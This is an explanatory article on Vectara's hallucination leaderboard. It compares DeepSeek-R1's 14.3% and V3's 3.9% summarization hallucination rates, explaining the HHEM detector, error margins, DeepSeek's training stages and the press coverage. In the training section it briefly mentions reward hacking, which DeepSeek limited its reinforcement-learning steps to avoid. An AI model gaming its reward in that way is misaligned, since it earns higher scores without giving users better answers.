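# DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3: hallucination rates in document summarization, 2025 to 2026

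## How the leaderboard counts hallucinations, and how V3 and R1 are related

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the large language models DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. V3 is a chat model, which answers requests directly. R1 is a reasoning model, which DeepSeek trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer, chiefly to improve its results in mathematics, programming and science. DeepSeek built both from the same base model but trained them differently afterwards.

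Language models sometimes add information to a summary that is not in the original document. Vectara keeps a public ranking of models by how often they do this. In its January 2025 post *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, Vectara reported a rate of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. These rates depend on a particular definition of hallucination, a set of about a thousand short texts, and the classifications of an automatic detector.

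### What counts as a hallucination

In summarization, a hallucination is content in a summary that the source text does not support, even if it is true. People often use the word more broadly, for any false statement by a language model. A summary is faithful if it contains only what its source text supports.

Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, the documentation page for an open version of its detector, illustrates the point with a source text that reads "The capital of France is Berlin". A model that gives the capital as Paris has hallucinated, because it drew on its training instead of the text, while a model that repeats "Berlin" is faithful to the source even though the claim is false. "I visited Iowa" is also a hallucination if the source reads "I visited the United States", but a source that reads "I visited Iowa" does support "I visited the United States".

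Vectara had practical reasons for choosing this definition. Its *Hallucination Leaderboard* page argues that nobody can check answers to arbitrary questions in a uniform way, since outsiders do not know what data each model was trained on. Without a reference text, a judge would need to know at least as much as the models it judges. With a source text, it only has to compare two pieces of writing. The definition also fits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common commercial use in which a search engine finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. For example, a law firm that uses RAG on its own contracts wants answers that match those contracts, even where they differ from typical ones.

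Vectara also calls the summarization rate a good analogue for how truthful a model is overall. That is hard to reconcile with the definition, because the test cannot catch a falsehood that a model copies from its source, and it penalizes true additions. *HalluLens* (2025), an academic hallucination benchmark that also reviews existing tests, offers a safer reading. It classifies the leaderboard as a measure of "intrinsic" hallucination, meaning inconsistency with the input, rather than of factual accuracy.

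A benign hallucination is an addition that is absent from the source but supported by world knowledge or common sense. Suppose a passage reads, "Heavy snow closed Narita Airport for six hours on Thursday. Airlines cancelled 140 flights." A model summarizes it as "Heavy snow shut Japan's Narita Airport for six hours on Thursday, and airlines cancelled 140 flights." The word "Japan's" is not in the passage, but it is correct, and most readers would accept or even welcome it. If the model had written that the closure stranded 20,000 passengers, neither the passage nor world knowledge would have supported the addition.

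*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaithBench, a dataset in which human annotators sorted hallucinations into unwanted, benign and questionable. The leaderboard only passes or fails each summary, so a summary can fail for "Japan's" as well as for 20,000 invented passengers.

### The test set and the prompt

Vectara launched the leaderboard in November 2023 and used its original test set until October 2025, then moved to a larger and harder one. The original set holds about 1,000 short documents, primarily from the CNN/Daily Mail corpus, a collection of news articles long used in summarization research. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, give a somewhat wider list of sources that includes BBC News and Wikipedia.

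Many of the documents are very short. Tamber and colleagues report that the median is about 217 words and that a quarter have 42 words or fewer. The average summary by V3 or R1 is roughly twice as long as a 42-word document. A passage that short has almost nothing to condense, so a model that tries to write an informative paragraph soon runs out of material. Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, the post that introduced the leaderboard, gives an extreme example. A chat version of PaLM, an older Google model, was given a single sentence identifying Veeru Devgan as an Indian stunt choreographer and film director. It wrote a paragraph about his family, film credits and reputation, and got some of the family relations wrong.

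Another passage in the same post reports that police found plants in "an elaborate grow house" near Ashbourne and arrested a man in his late 40s. PaLM's summary described them as cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000. Most readers would have guessed that the plants were cannabis, but nothing in the passage supports the £100,000 figure. Under the leaderboard's rules, either addition alone would make the summary count as hallucinated.

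Every model receives the same prompt, in which it is a chat bot that answers questions using data and must "stick to the answers provided solely by the text in the passage". It must then write a concise summary of the passage that follows, covering the core pieces of information. The wording does not make clear whether adding a small clarification, such as a country or a first name, breaks the rule. Vectara removed this ambiguity in its prompt for the later test set by forbidding inference and the use of internal knowledge.

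Vectara runs the models at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next fragment of text; at 0 it always picks the most likely one, so repeated runs give similar results. Vectara accessed both DeepSeek models through DeepSeek's own online service, requesting V3 as "deepseek-chat" and R1 as "deepseek-reasoner". Vectara also lists "deepseek-chat" as the name for V2.5 and for the March 2025 update of V3, so the version it referred to depended on the date of the request.

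Models sometimes decline to summarize a document. Some of the news stories mention violence or a pornographic website, which can trigger a content filter even when the article is innocuous. Vectara treats a response of five words or fewer as a refusal. A model's answer rate is the share of documents it summarizes, which is 100% for both V3 and R1. To keep the comparison fair, Vectara computes the hallucination rate only on the 831 of 1,000 documents that every model on the list summarized. Otherwise, a model could improve its rate by declining difficult articles. The other 169 documents are excluded for every model, including those that summarized them.

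The leaderboard also gives the average length of each model's summaries. A longer summary has more room for errors, but length and hallucination rate are only loosely related. OpenAI's o1-preview averages 119.3 words with a hallucination rate of 3.3%, while Google's small Flan-T5-large averages 20.9 words with a rate of 18.3%. V3 averages 88.2 words and R1 77.1, so R1's higher rate does not come from longer summaries. R1's short average also indicates that Vectara measured its final answer without the chain of thought, which would have made the text far longer.

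The leaderboard has no column for summary quality. Tamber and colleagues point out that a program that copied sentences from the article, or the whole article, would avoid hallucination altogether.

### How the detector works

About 130 models each summarize a thousand documents, which is too much for people to check, so a program scores the summaries. Vectara calls it the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, or HHEM, after Simon Mark Hughes, who led its original development. HHEM is a small language model that Vectara trained as a classifier on datasets from earlier research into the consistency of summaries. It takes a source text and a summary and returns a number from 0 (the source does not support the summary at all) to 1 (the source fully supports it). A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

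HHEM-2.1-Open, the version that anyone can download, has about 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That is tiny beside the models it judges. Its input follows a fixed template, which asks whether a "hypothesis" is true given a "premise", and it has two outputs, one for "hallucinated" and one for "consistent". The value for "consistent" is the score. Vectara publishes the scores for a few test pairs:

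| Source text | Statement to judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Berlin. | The capital of France is Paris. | 0.011 |
| I am in United States | I am in California. | 0.129 |
| I am in California | I am in United States. | 0.647 |
| Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny. | Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg. | 0.054 |

The last pair comes from a real mistake, in which a model summarizing an article about the boxer Manny Pacquiao wrote that he admired the actor Mark Wahlberg, when it was Wahlberg who admired him. All four scores fall on the correct side of 0.5. The third is well below 1, even though being in California does imply being in the United States, so a correct inference can score not far above 0.5.

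Scores from different versions of the detector, HHEM, are not interchangeable, so hallucination rates based on them cannot be compared. Vectara used HHEM-2.1 for V3 and R1 in January 2025. *HHEM 2.1*, its announcement of that version, gives the example of a short passage about the film *Boyhood* that names no director. A summary of the passage credits Richard Linklater as director and adds writing credits. Linklater did direct the film, but the passage supports neither addition. The open version of HHEM-1.0 rated the summary faithful, with a near-perfect score of 0.98, while HHEM-2.1 rated it hallucinated, with a score of 0.26.

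The usual alternative to a trained detector is an LLM judge, a general language model asked whether the source supports the summary. Vectara objects that such judges are slow and expensive, and that one language model may share another's blind spots. HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card to check a text of 4,096 tokens (word fragments), while a method that queried GPT-4 could take 35 seconds. Vectara also found that verdicts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed sharply from those other researchers had published for the same data, and suspected that OpenAI's model updates were the reason.

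HHEM is far from infallible, though, and Vectara has never claimed otherwise. Tamber and colleagues checked HHEM-2.1-Open against human labels on four datasets. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries the detector catches and the share of faithful ones it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. Given whole summaries, the detector scored 76.6% on a dataset of older models' summaries, 69.4% on summaries of meetings, 64.4% on a set of news summaries called RAGTruth, and 52.6% on FaithBench. The FaithBench figure is somewhat unfair to HHEM, because the dataset's makers picked articles on which detectors, including HHEM, disagreed. GPT-4o as an LLM judge did better on all four datasets, reaching 85.1% on RAGTruth with the best prompt tried.

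On RAGTruth, the open detector, HHEM-2.1-Open, errs mostly by missing hallucinations. Vectara reports a recall of 31.9%, meaning that it caught about a third of the hallucinated summaries. Its precision was 75.6%, meaning that about three in four of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated.

These figures may not fully apply to the 14.3% and the 3.9%, because accounts conflict on which version of HHEM produced those two rates. Tamber and colleagues say the leaderboard used the open version, but Vectara states on the leaderboard page that it used the commercial HHEM-2.1, which cannot be downloaded. The leaderboard page is the more direct record, and Vectara's later descriptions of its method also refer to a commercial detector. Recall can differ greatly between the open and commercial versions. In Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, a newer commercial version, HHEM-2.3, has a recall of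 at least 75.8% on the RAGTruth summaries, while the open one never exceeds 37.7%. The published error rates of HHEM-2.1-Open are therefore a rough guide to the kind of mistakes HHEM makes, but not the error rates behind the two DeepSeek figures.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the leaderboard because high hallucination rates in well-known models help advertise its products. It sells a platform for retrieval-augmented generation that attaches an HHEM score to every query, and a Hallucination Corrector that rewrites unsupported passages. Its post introducing the new test set ends by recommending both HHEM and the corrector to readers with a hallucination problem. However, Vectara put the source documents and the models' summaries from the original test online, so anyone can judge them again, and the least favorable accuracy figures for HHEM come from a paper that Vectara's own staff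 wrote with researchers at the University of Waterloo.

### Rates, error margins and relative change

The hallucination rate is a simple proportion:

p = k / n

Here n is the number of summaries scored and k is the number flagged, meaning those with an HHEM score below 0.5. With n = 831, the published rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3 can only correspond to 119 and 32 flagged summaries. Each flagged summary counts once, whether it contains one stray adjective or five invented facts, so the rate does not measure how many errors the summaries contain or how serious they are.

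A different selection of 831 news articles would have produced slightly different rates. The standard error estimates the size of this variation. If each summary is treated as an independent trial that comes out hallucinated with probability p, a single trial has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n trials divides the variance by n, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the rate:

standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

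For the two models this gives:

R1: sqrt(0.143 × 0.857 / 831) ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2 percentage points

V3: sqrt(0.039 × 0.961 / 831) ≈ 0.007, or about 0.7 percentage points

A range of two standard errors on either side of a measured rate covers the true value about 95% of the time. That range is roughly 11.9% to 16.7% for R1 and 2.6% to 5.2% for V3, so the two ranges are far apart. The difference between the rates is 10.4 points, more than seven times its standard error of about 1.4 points. That standard error is the square root of the sum of the two rates' squared standard errors, a formula that assumes the rates are independent. They are not strictly independent, because both models summarized the same articles. If the same articles tend to cause hallucinations in both models, the standard error of the difference is even smaller.

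Smaller gaps on the leaderboard are less reliable. DeepSeek's older V2.5 has a hallucination rate of 2.4%, against 3.9% for V3. That difference of 1.5 points has a standard error of about 0.9, so it could be due to chance in the choice of articles, and these numbers alone are not enough to conclude that V3 hallucinates more than V2.5.

The formula covers chance in the choice of documents and nothing else. Mistakes by the detector come on top, and more documents would not remove them. The rate that a detector reports mixes two groups of summaries:

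reported rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful summaries that the detector wrongly flags. For HHEM-2.1-Open on the RAGTruth summaries, the published recall and balanced accuracy imply a rate of about 3%. False alarms must be rarer than that for the best models on the leaderboard, because they count toward the published hallucination rates, which are only 0.6% and 0.7% for those models on the same 831 documents. They could be more frequent for a model with a different writing style, and if the rate were 3% for V3, false alarms could make up most of its 3.9%. The leaderboard offers no comparable check on recall. If HHEM overlooked many hallucinations, the true rates of V3 and R1 would both be higher than the published ones.

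A change in hallucination rate can be given in percentage points or in relative terms, and the two are easy to confuse. R1's rate of 14.3% is 10.4 percentage points higher than V3's 3.9%. In relative terms, it is 3.7 times as high, which Vectara rounds to fourfold, or an increase of 267%. A fall from 14.3% to 3.9% would also be 10.4 points, but a relative reduction of 73%. DeepSeek's later claims of improvement are in relative terms, which are hard to interpret without the starting rate. Halving a rate of 14.3% removes about 7 points, while halving 3.9% removes about 2, a change barely distinguishable from chance on this test.

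### From a common base to V3 and R1

DeepSeek trains a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous text collection. The resulting base model has wide knowledge but tends not to follow instructions. Post-training then shapes how it responds to people. V3 and R1 share the same pre-training.

V3 and R1 share a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computing power by sending each token through only a few of the network's many specialized parts. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens and then extended the length of text it can handle to 128,000 tokens. Short news articles are far below that limit, so neither model had to drop part of a passage to make it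 fit.

To turn the base into V3, DeepSeek applied supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The two stages took 5,000 of the 2.788 million processor hours used to train the whole model, about 0.2%. Training of this kind can therefore change a model's behaviour towards its users a good deal while using very little processor time compared with building the base.

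R1's route was longer. DeepSeek describes it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), beginning with an experimental model, R1-Zero, that skipped supervised fine-tuning altogether. DeepSeek gave the base model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, and training compared every attempt with the rest of its group:

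advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training made attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Although the reward did not depend on the reasoning itself, the chains of thought grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts. R1-Zero became strong at mathematics, but its text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

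R1 was DeepSeek's attempt to keep the reasoning and repair the rest. The company again started from V3-Base and went through four stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on several thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with an added reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
3. A new round of supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek had the model generate many answers and kept the good ones, a method called rejection sampling, and added material unrelated to reasoning, such as writing tasks.
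4. A second round of reinforcement learning, meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful while refining its reasoning further.

The fourth stage is the most relevant to summarization because it rewards answers to ordinary requests that have no single correct solution. No program can check such answers, so DeepSeek trained a reward model to score them. It had V3 compare the answers in each of 66,000 pairs four times, in random order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear average preference, and it matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones. A separate reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, scored answers for harmlessness.

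DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward only to what *DeepSeek-R1* calls the "final summary", which means the answer that follows the chain of thought in any task, not a document summary. The reward was based on how useful and relevant this answer was to the user. The harmlessness reward also covered the chain of thought.

DeepSeek used general requests and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 training steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to get higher scores without giving better answers. The other rewards in the formula for this stage concern correct solutions, format and language, and none of them specifically compares an answer with a document that the user has supplied. A reward for usefulness could in principle penalise an invented detail, but it could just as well favour a helpful detail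 that isn't in the document.

V3 was also trained with such rewards. DeepSeek based R1's reward models on the procedure it had used for V3, with a similar mix of requests and preference pairs, so the helpfulness stage is not a clear difference between the two models.

During V3's post-training, DeepSeek also distilled reasoning ability into it by training it on the output of a model from the R1 series. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how V3 acquired R1's patterns of verification and reflection while DeepSeek controlled the style and length of its answers. V3 had therefore already absorbed some of R1's training when Vectara tested it, and is not simply R1 without the reasoning.

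R1 and V3 are still unusually good for comparison because their common base gives them the same pre-training data, size and architecture. These differ between models from different companies, and any of them could affect how a model summarizes. A gap between R1 and V3 on the same articles must come from post-training, the chain of thought that R1 writes before each summary, or both.

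## January 2025: R1 scores 14.3% and V3 scores 3.9%

DeepSeek released R1 on its website and API on 20 January 2025, according to its release note (DeepSeek, 2025). Vectara's post gives the date as 10 January, which is when DeepSeek's chatbot app came out. Vectara tested R1 through the API, so it had at most eleven days to run the test and publish before the end of the month.

Forrest Bao, Chenyu Xu and Ofer Mendelevitch wrote the post for Vectara. They were preparing to add R1 to the leaderboard and followed its usual procedure. They then judged the summaries both with HHEM-2.1 and with general language models applying a method from Google.

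### Four judgments of the same summaries

Google's method comes from *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which a model answers a request using only a supplied document. An LLM judge reads the document and the response and gives a yes-or-no verdict. One informative claim without support in the document fails the whole response, but the judge may pass claims that "do not require grounding". Because language models tend to rate their own output favorably, the benchmark averages the results of three judges from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

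Vectara used the same three judges but reported them in pairs. The last two columns below follow from its figures.

| Judge | R1 | V3 | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 10.4 | 3.7 |
| FACTS method, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.38 | 1.5 |
| FACTS method, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 1.10 | 1.6 |
| FACTS method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.20 | 1.4 |

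R1 has the higher hallucination rate in every row, and Vectara stressed this consistency. But the size of the difference varies by evaluator: R1's rate is nearly four times V3's with HHEM and about one and a half times V3's with the LLM judges.

Almost all of the disagreement between HHEM and the LLM judges is about R1. Out of every 100 summaries, HHEM flags 10 or 11 more than the judges do for R1 and one or two more for V3.

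Vectara does not explain how it combined two judges into one figure. If each figure is a plain average of two rates, as in Google's method, the rates of the individual judges follow from simple algebra. GPT-4o's rate for R1, for example, is 4.37 + 3.09 − 3.89 = 3.57%. The same calculation gives these approximate rates:

| Judge | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 2.3% |
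| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.6% | 1.7% |

On that assumption, Claude flags about the same share of V3's summaries as HHEM does (3.7% against 3.9%). But it flags only about a third as many of R1's. A general difference in strictness therefore cannot explain the gap between the methods.

The LLM judges miss many ungrounded responses. Jacovi and colleagues tested their judges on 402 responses that people had already labeled. With the prompts the researchers chose, GPT-4o passed 32% of the ungrounded responses, Claude 45% and Gemini 56%. These error rates do not transfer directly to Vectara's test, because the documents in Google's benchmark average about 2,500 tokens and the requests are more varied. The judges also rejected between 5% and 17% of the grounded responses, more than the share of V3's summaries they flagged for Vectara.

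If a judge overlooks the same share of hallucinations in both models' summaries, both rates fall but the ratio between them stays the same. For the ratio to drop from 3.7 to 1.5, the LLM judges would have to overlook a larger share of R1's hallucinations than of V3's, or HHEM would have to raise more false alarms on R1's summaries. The first explanation is plausible because a judge could apply the exemption for claims that need no grounding to correct details that everybody knows. R1 seems to add many such details. Vectara's follow-up post, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, reports that human annotators classed 33 of 46 hallucinated R1 summaries as benign, in a sample chosen from articles on which HHEM had judged the two models differently.

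### Sampling error

Chance in the choice of articles does not explain the difference that HHEM found. With 831 articles, the gap has a standard error of 1.39 points if the two rates are independent, which gives:

95% interval = 10.4 ± 1.96 × 1.39, or about 7.7 to 13.1 points

A formula for paired results avoids the assumption of independence. Let b be the number of articles on which only R1 failed, c the number on which only V3 failed, and n the total:

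standard error = sqrt(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

HHEM flagged 119 summaries by R1 and 32 by V3, so b − c is 87 regardless of how many articles both models failed on. If R1 failed on all 32 articles that V3 failed on, b is 87, c is 0 and the standard error is 1.1 points. If the models never failed on the same article, b is 119, c is 32 and the standard error is 1.4 points. The interval is far from zero in both cases.

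R1's answers also varied from run to run. Vectara generally sets the temperature to 0, but DeepSeek's *Reasoning Model*, the documentation for the service Vectara used, lists temperature as a setting that R1 does not support. Including it in a request has no effect and produces no error. The usage notes for *DeepSeek-R1* recommend a temperature of 0.6 and, for testing, averaging several runs. Vectara reported a single rate, and a second run would probably have given a slightly different one.

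That variation does not widen the interval, because the standard error of 1.2 points for R1's own rate already includes uncertainty from both the choice of article and the model's random choice of words. The variance of a yes-or-no result with an average probability p is at most p(1 − p), whichever source the uncertainty comes from.

The gaps between the LLM judges' rates are much less secure. Their percentages do not fit a set of 831 articles, since 2.99% of 831 would be 24.8 summaries. They do fit about a thousand (30 of 1,005 is 2.99%), so Vectara probably gave the judges the full set. With n = 1,005 and the formula for independent rates, the results are:

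| Judges | Gap in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.38 | 0.84 | −0.3 to 3.0 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.10 | 0.70 | −0.3 to 2.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.4 to 2.8 |

All three intervals include zero. The paired formula might narrow them, but it requires the verdicts on individual articles. The agreement among the three pairs is weaker evidence than it appears, because each judge belongs to two pairs and all the judges read the same summaries. Vectara wrote that R1 hallucinated at "significantly higher rates" by every method, but its published figures establish statistical significance only for HHEM.

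### HHEM scores and the borderline hypothesis

The fourfold increase surprised Vectara, so it looked at the HHEM scores behind the rates, where anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

| | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Median score | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Standard deviation | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The two models have nearly the same median HHEM score, which is the score of the middle-ranked summary. By this measure, a typical R1 summary is about as faithful as a typical V3 summary. R1's lower mean and wider spread come from a minority of summaries with much lower scores.

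Vectara inferred that R1's rate is nearly four times as high as V3's because R1 writes many more "borderline" summaries. A fixed cut-off can have this effect. Suppose that two models each summarize 100 articles and score 0.93 on 90 of them. On the other ten, one model scores 0.55 and the other 0.45. Their mean scores are 0.89 and 0.88, but their hallucination rates are 0% and 10%. If R1's rate arose in this way, it would be a poor measure of how much worse R1's summaries were.

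The published statistics allow a rough test. R1's mean score is a weighted average of the 14.3% of summaries that HHEM flagged and the 85.7% that it did not:

0.82 = 0.143 × (mean of flagged) + 0.857 × (mean of unflagged)

If the unflagged summaries average 0.91, the same as R1's median, then the flagged ones average about 0.28, well below the cut-off. The published standard deviation of 0.23 is consistent with this. Two groups of these sizes, centered on 0.28 and 0.91, would have a standard deviation of 0.22 with no variation within either group, and a little variation raises it to 0.23.

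The borderline hypothesis fits less well. If the flagged summaries averaged 0.45, the unflagged ones would have to average 0.88 to give the right mean, and the gap between the two groups would produce a standard deviation of only 0.15. The rest of the spread would have to come from variation among the unflagged summaries. About a fifth of them could score just above 0.5 and the others near 0.98, but then R1's median would also be near 0.98 instead of 0.91. More complicated distributions can still match the mean, median and standard deviation, so Vectara's explanation remains possible, but these figures make it unlikely that most of R1's flagged summaries narrowly missed the cut-off.

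A score near 0.28 does not mean that the added content was false or serious. HHEM-2.1 gave 0.26 to the summary that named Richard Linklater as the director of *Boyhood*, which is true but absent from the passage. R1 would probably score low if it often added clear, specific details that its sources lack, including correct ones.

V3's standard deviation of 0.06 cannot be right if it describes the same summaries as the 3.9% rate. Every flagged summary scores below 0.5, which is at least 0.42 below V3's mean of 0.92. The flagged summaries alone would therefore add at least 0.039 × 0.42², or 0.0069, to the variance, making the standard deviation at least 0.08. With a standard deviation of 0.06, at most about 2% of the scores could fall below the 0.5 cut-off.

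Either a misprint or statistics from a different batch of summaries would explain this. The post contains other errors besides the release date, such as describing lower HHEM scores as better in a caption. Vectara's remark that R1's standard deviation is four times V3's depends on the doubtful figure of 0.06 for V3. If V3's is actually 0.08 or more, R1's is less than three times as large. R1's statistics are consistent with its hallucination rate, and the estimate of 0.28 doesn't use V3's standard deviation.

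### The comparison of o1 and GPT-4o

Vectara also asked whether reasoning generally increases hallucination. It repeated the test with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and chat model GPT-4o.

| Judge | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| FACTS method, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.00% | 1.49% |
| FACTS method, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| FACTS method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.39% | 1.89% |

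HHEM gives o1 a higher hallucination rate than GPT-4o, just as it gives R1 a higher rate than V3, but all three pairs of LLM judges give o1 the lower rate. GPT-4o's bias towards its own summaries cannot explain this, because it would have favored GPT-4o over o1, and o1 also has the lower rate with the pair that excludes GPT-4o.

These differences are too small to establish a direction. The HHEM gap is 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 0.7. For each pair of LLM judges, the gap is about half a point, or five summaries in a thousand, with a standard error of the same size. A few different articles could have reversed any of the four results.

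The HHEM scores of o1 and GPT-4o also differ little. The mean is 0.89 for o1 and 0.90 for GPT-4o, the medians are 0.93 and 0.94, and the standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.11. Vectara noted that these small differences run in the same direction as those between R1 and V3. However, average scores are a poor guide to the hallucination rate. V3's mean of 0.92 is higher than GPT-4o's, but its hallucination rate is more than twice as high.

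Vectara wrote that it was "still too early to draw conclusions" about whether reasoning makes models hallucinate more. It did suggest that OpenAI's models lose less faithfulness than DeepSeek's when they gain reasoning ability, and that DeepSeek might have avoided some of the loss with more careful training. The figures are compatible with this, but they contain no information about training. Vectara also gave no evidence that o1 and GPT-4o share a base model, as R1 and V3 do, so the two pairs may not be equivalent.

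Vectara ended the post by suggesting that HHEM may be better than LLM judges at catching hallucinations. The LLM judges agreed with HHEM where it had found a large difference, between V3 and R1, and disagreed only where it had found a slight one, between GPT-4o and o1. Vectara took this as a possible sign that HHEM detects small changes earlier. But the same pattern would appear if HHEM's small difference were due to chance. Deciding between these explanations requires human-labeled summaries, and the January post had none.

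The post's three authors later contributed to a paper that made such a comparison. Tamber and colleagues found that GPT-4o with the FACTS prompt reached an average balanced accuracy of 76.6% over four labeled datasets, against 65.8% for the open version of HHEM. This counts against the suggestion in the post, although Vectara used the commercial version for R1 and V3. The comparison is also weak on the point most relevant to R1. Tamber and colleagues excluded benign and questionable cases when scoring the detectors on FaithBench, so overlooking benign additions did not lower a judge's score on that dataset.

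### Press coverage in spring 2025

The 14.3% figure reached a wide audience on 5 May 2025, when The New York Times published an article by Cade Metz and Karen Weise on hallucinations in reasoning models. The New Savanna blog post *Hallucinations on the rise among more powerful AIs* (2025) quoted the article's opening the same day. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran the full text a day later as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025).

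Metz and Weise wrote that reasoning systems from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were producing more errors even as they improved at mathematics. They correctly described Vectara's test as summarizing news articles. They reported that companies such as OpenAI and Google had lowered their hallucination rates to 1% or 2%, but that rates had risen again with reasoning systems, to 14.3% for R1 and 6.8% for OpenAI's o3.

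The article does not mention V3. Without V3's 3.9% hallucination rate, readers are likely to compare R1 with other companies' models, which have rates of 1% to 2%, and the increase looks like a factor of seven or more instead of nearly four. The article also omits the LLM judges' estimates of R1's rate, which were between 3% and 4.4%, and the finding that many of R1's additions were benign.

The comparison also depends on which models are chosen. R1 and o3 had high hallucination rates, but Vectara's leaderboard as a whole did not show that reasoning models hallucinate more. When it was updated on 29 April, six days before the article appeared, several reasoning models were near the top. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had a rate of 0.8%, about half that of GPT-4o and among the lowest of all the models tested. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1.1%, against 0.8% for the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro, a difference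 of two or three articles. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 4.5% with extended reasoning and 4.4% without it.

Metz and Weise also discussed results from other tests, including a rate of 79% for OpenAI's o4-mini. That figure comes from SimpleQA, in which a model answers general questions without a document to consult. A hallucination on SimpleQA is a false answer, while on Vectara's test it is a statement the document doesn't support, which may well be true. The article uses the same word for both, which makes the 79% and 14.3% rates look comparable.

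The Star's text gives two possible causes. Laura Perez-Beltrachini, a University of Edinburgh researcher, said that models trained intensively on one task begin to forget others. Metz and Weise added that a model working through a problem in steps can make a mistake at each step, and that these mistakes can build up. They cited no experiment that tested either idea on summaries. They also quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, Gaby Raila, who denied that hallucinations are "inherently more prevalent in reasoning models".

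Other outlets broadened the claim. Tangermann wrote in *The AI Industry Has a Huge Problem*, an article on the technology site Futurism based on the Times article, that AI hallucinates more the smarter it gets. In June, Schwarz (2025) wrote in *AI Hallucinations Are Getting Worse. What Can We Do About It?*, an article on the technology site Built In, that R1 and o3 produce more false outputs than their predecessors. Vectara's January test could not have shown that about R1, since neither HHEM nor the LLM judges checked whether the added content was false.

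## Early 2025: Vectara looks for the cause

V3 and R1 share a base model, so R1's higher hallucination rate had to come from its post-training, from the chain of thought it writes before each summary, or from both. Vectara investigated the cause in a follow-up post by Chenyu Xu and Ofer Mendelevitch, who had written the January post with a third author.

The chain of thought was the obvious suspect. On the leaderboard, four reasoning models had higher rates than chat models from the same companies:

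| Reasoning model | Chat model | Rate of the reasoning model | Rate of the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.1% | 3.0% |
| R1 | V3 | 14.3% | 3.9% |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The gaps for OpenAI's and Google's models are under one point and could be due to chance. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has an even higher rate than R1, but HHEM may have scored some of QwQ's reasoning along with its summaries. According to Vectara's leaderboard, QwQ's summaries average 201.5 words, three times as many as Qwen2.5's. R1's summaries are shorter than V3's, so their length is no reason to suspect the same error.

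### V3 with R1's reasoning

Vectara took the chain of thought that R1 had written for each passage, inserted it into V3's prompt, and told V3 to use it to write a concise summary. In a second variant, V3 received no outside reasoning, but the prompt included "Let's think step-by-step", a common way to make a chat model write out intermediate steps. HHEM gave these rates:

| Model writing the summary | Reasoning before the summary | Hallucination rate |
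|---|---|---|
| R1 | R1's own | 14.3% |
| V3 | None | 3.9% |
| V3 | R1's | 3.3% |
| V3 | V3's own, step by step | 1.5% |

V3 worked from the text of R1's reasoning but did not repeat many of R1's additions, so that text is not enough to cause them.

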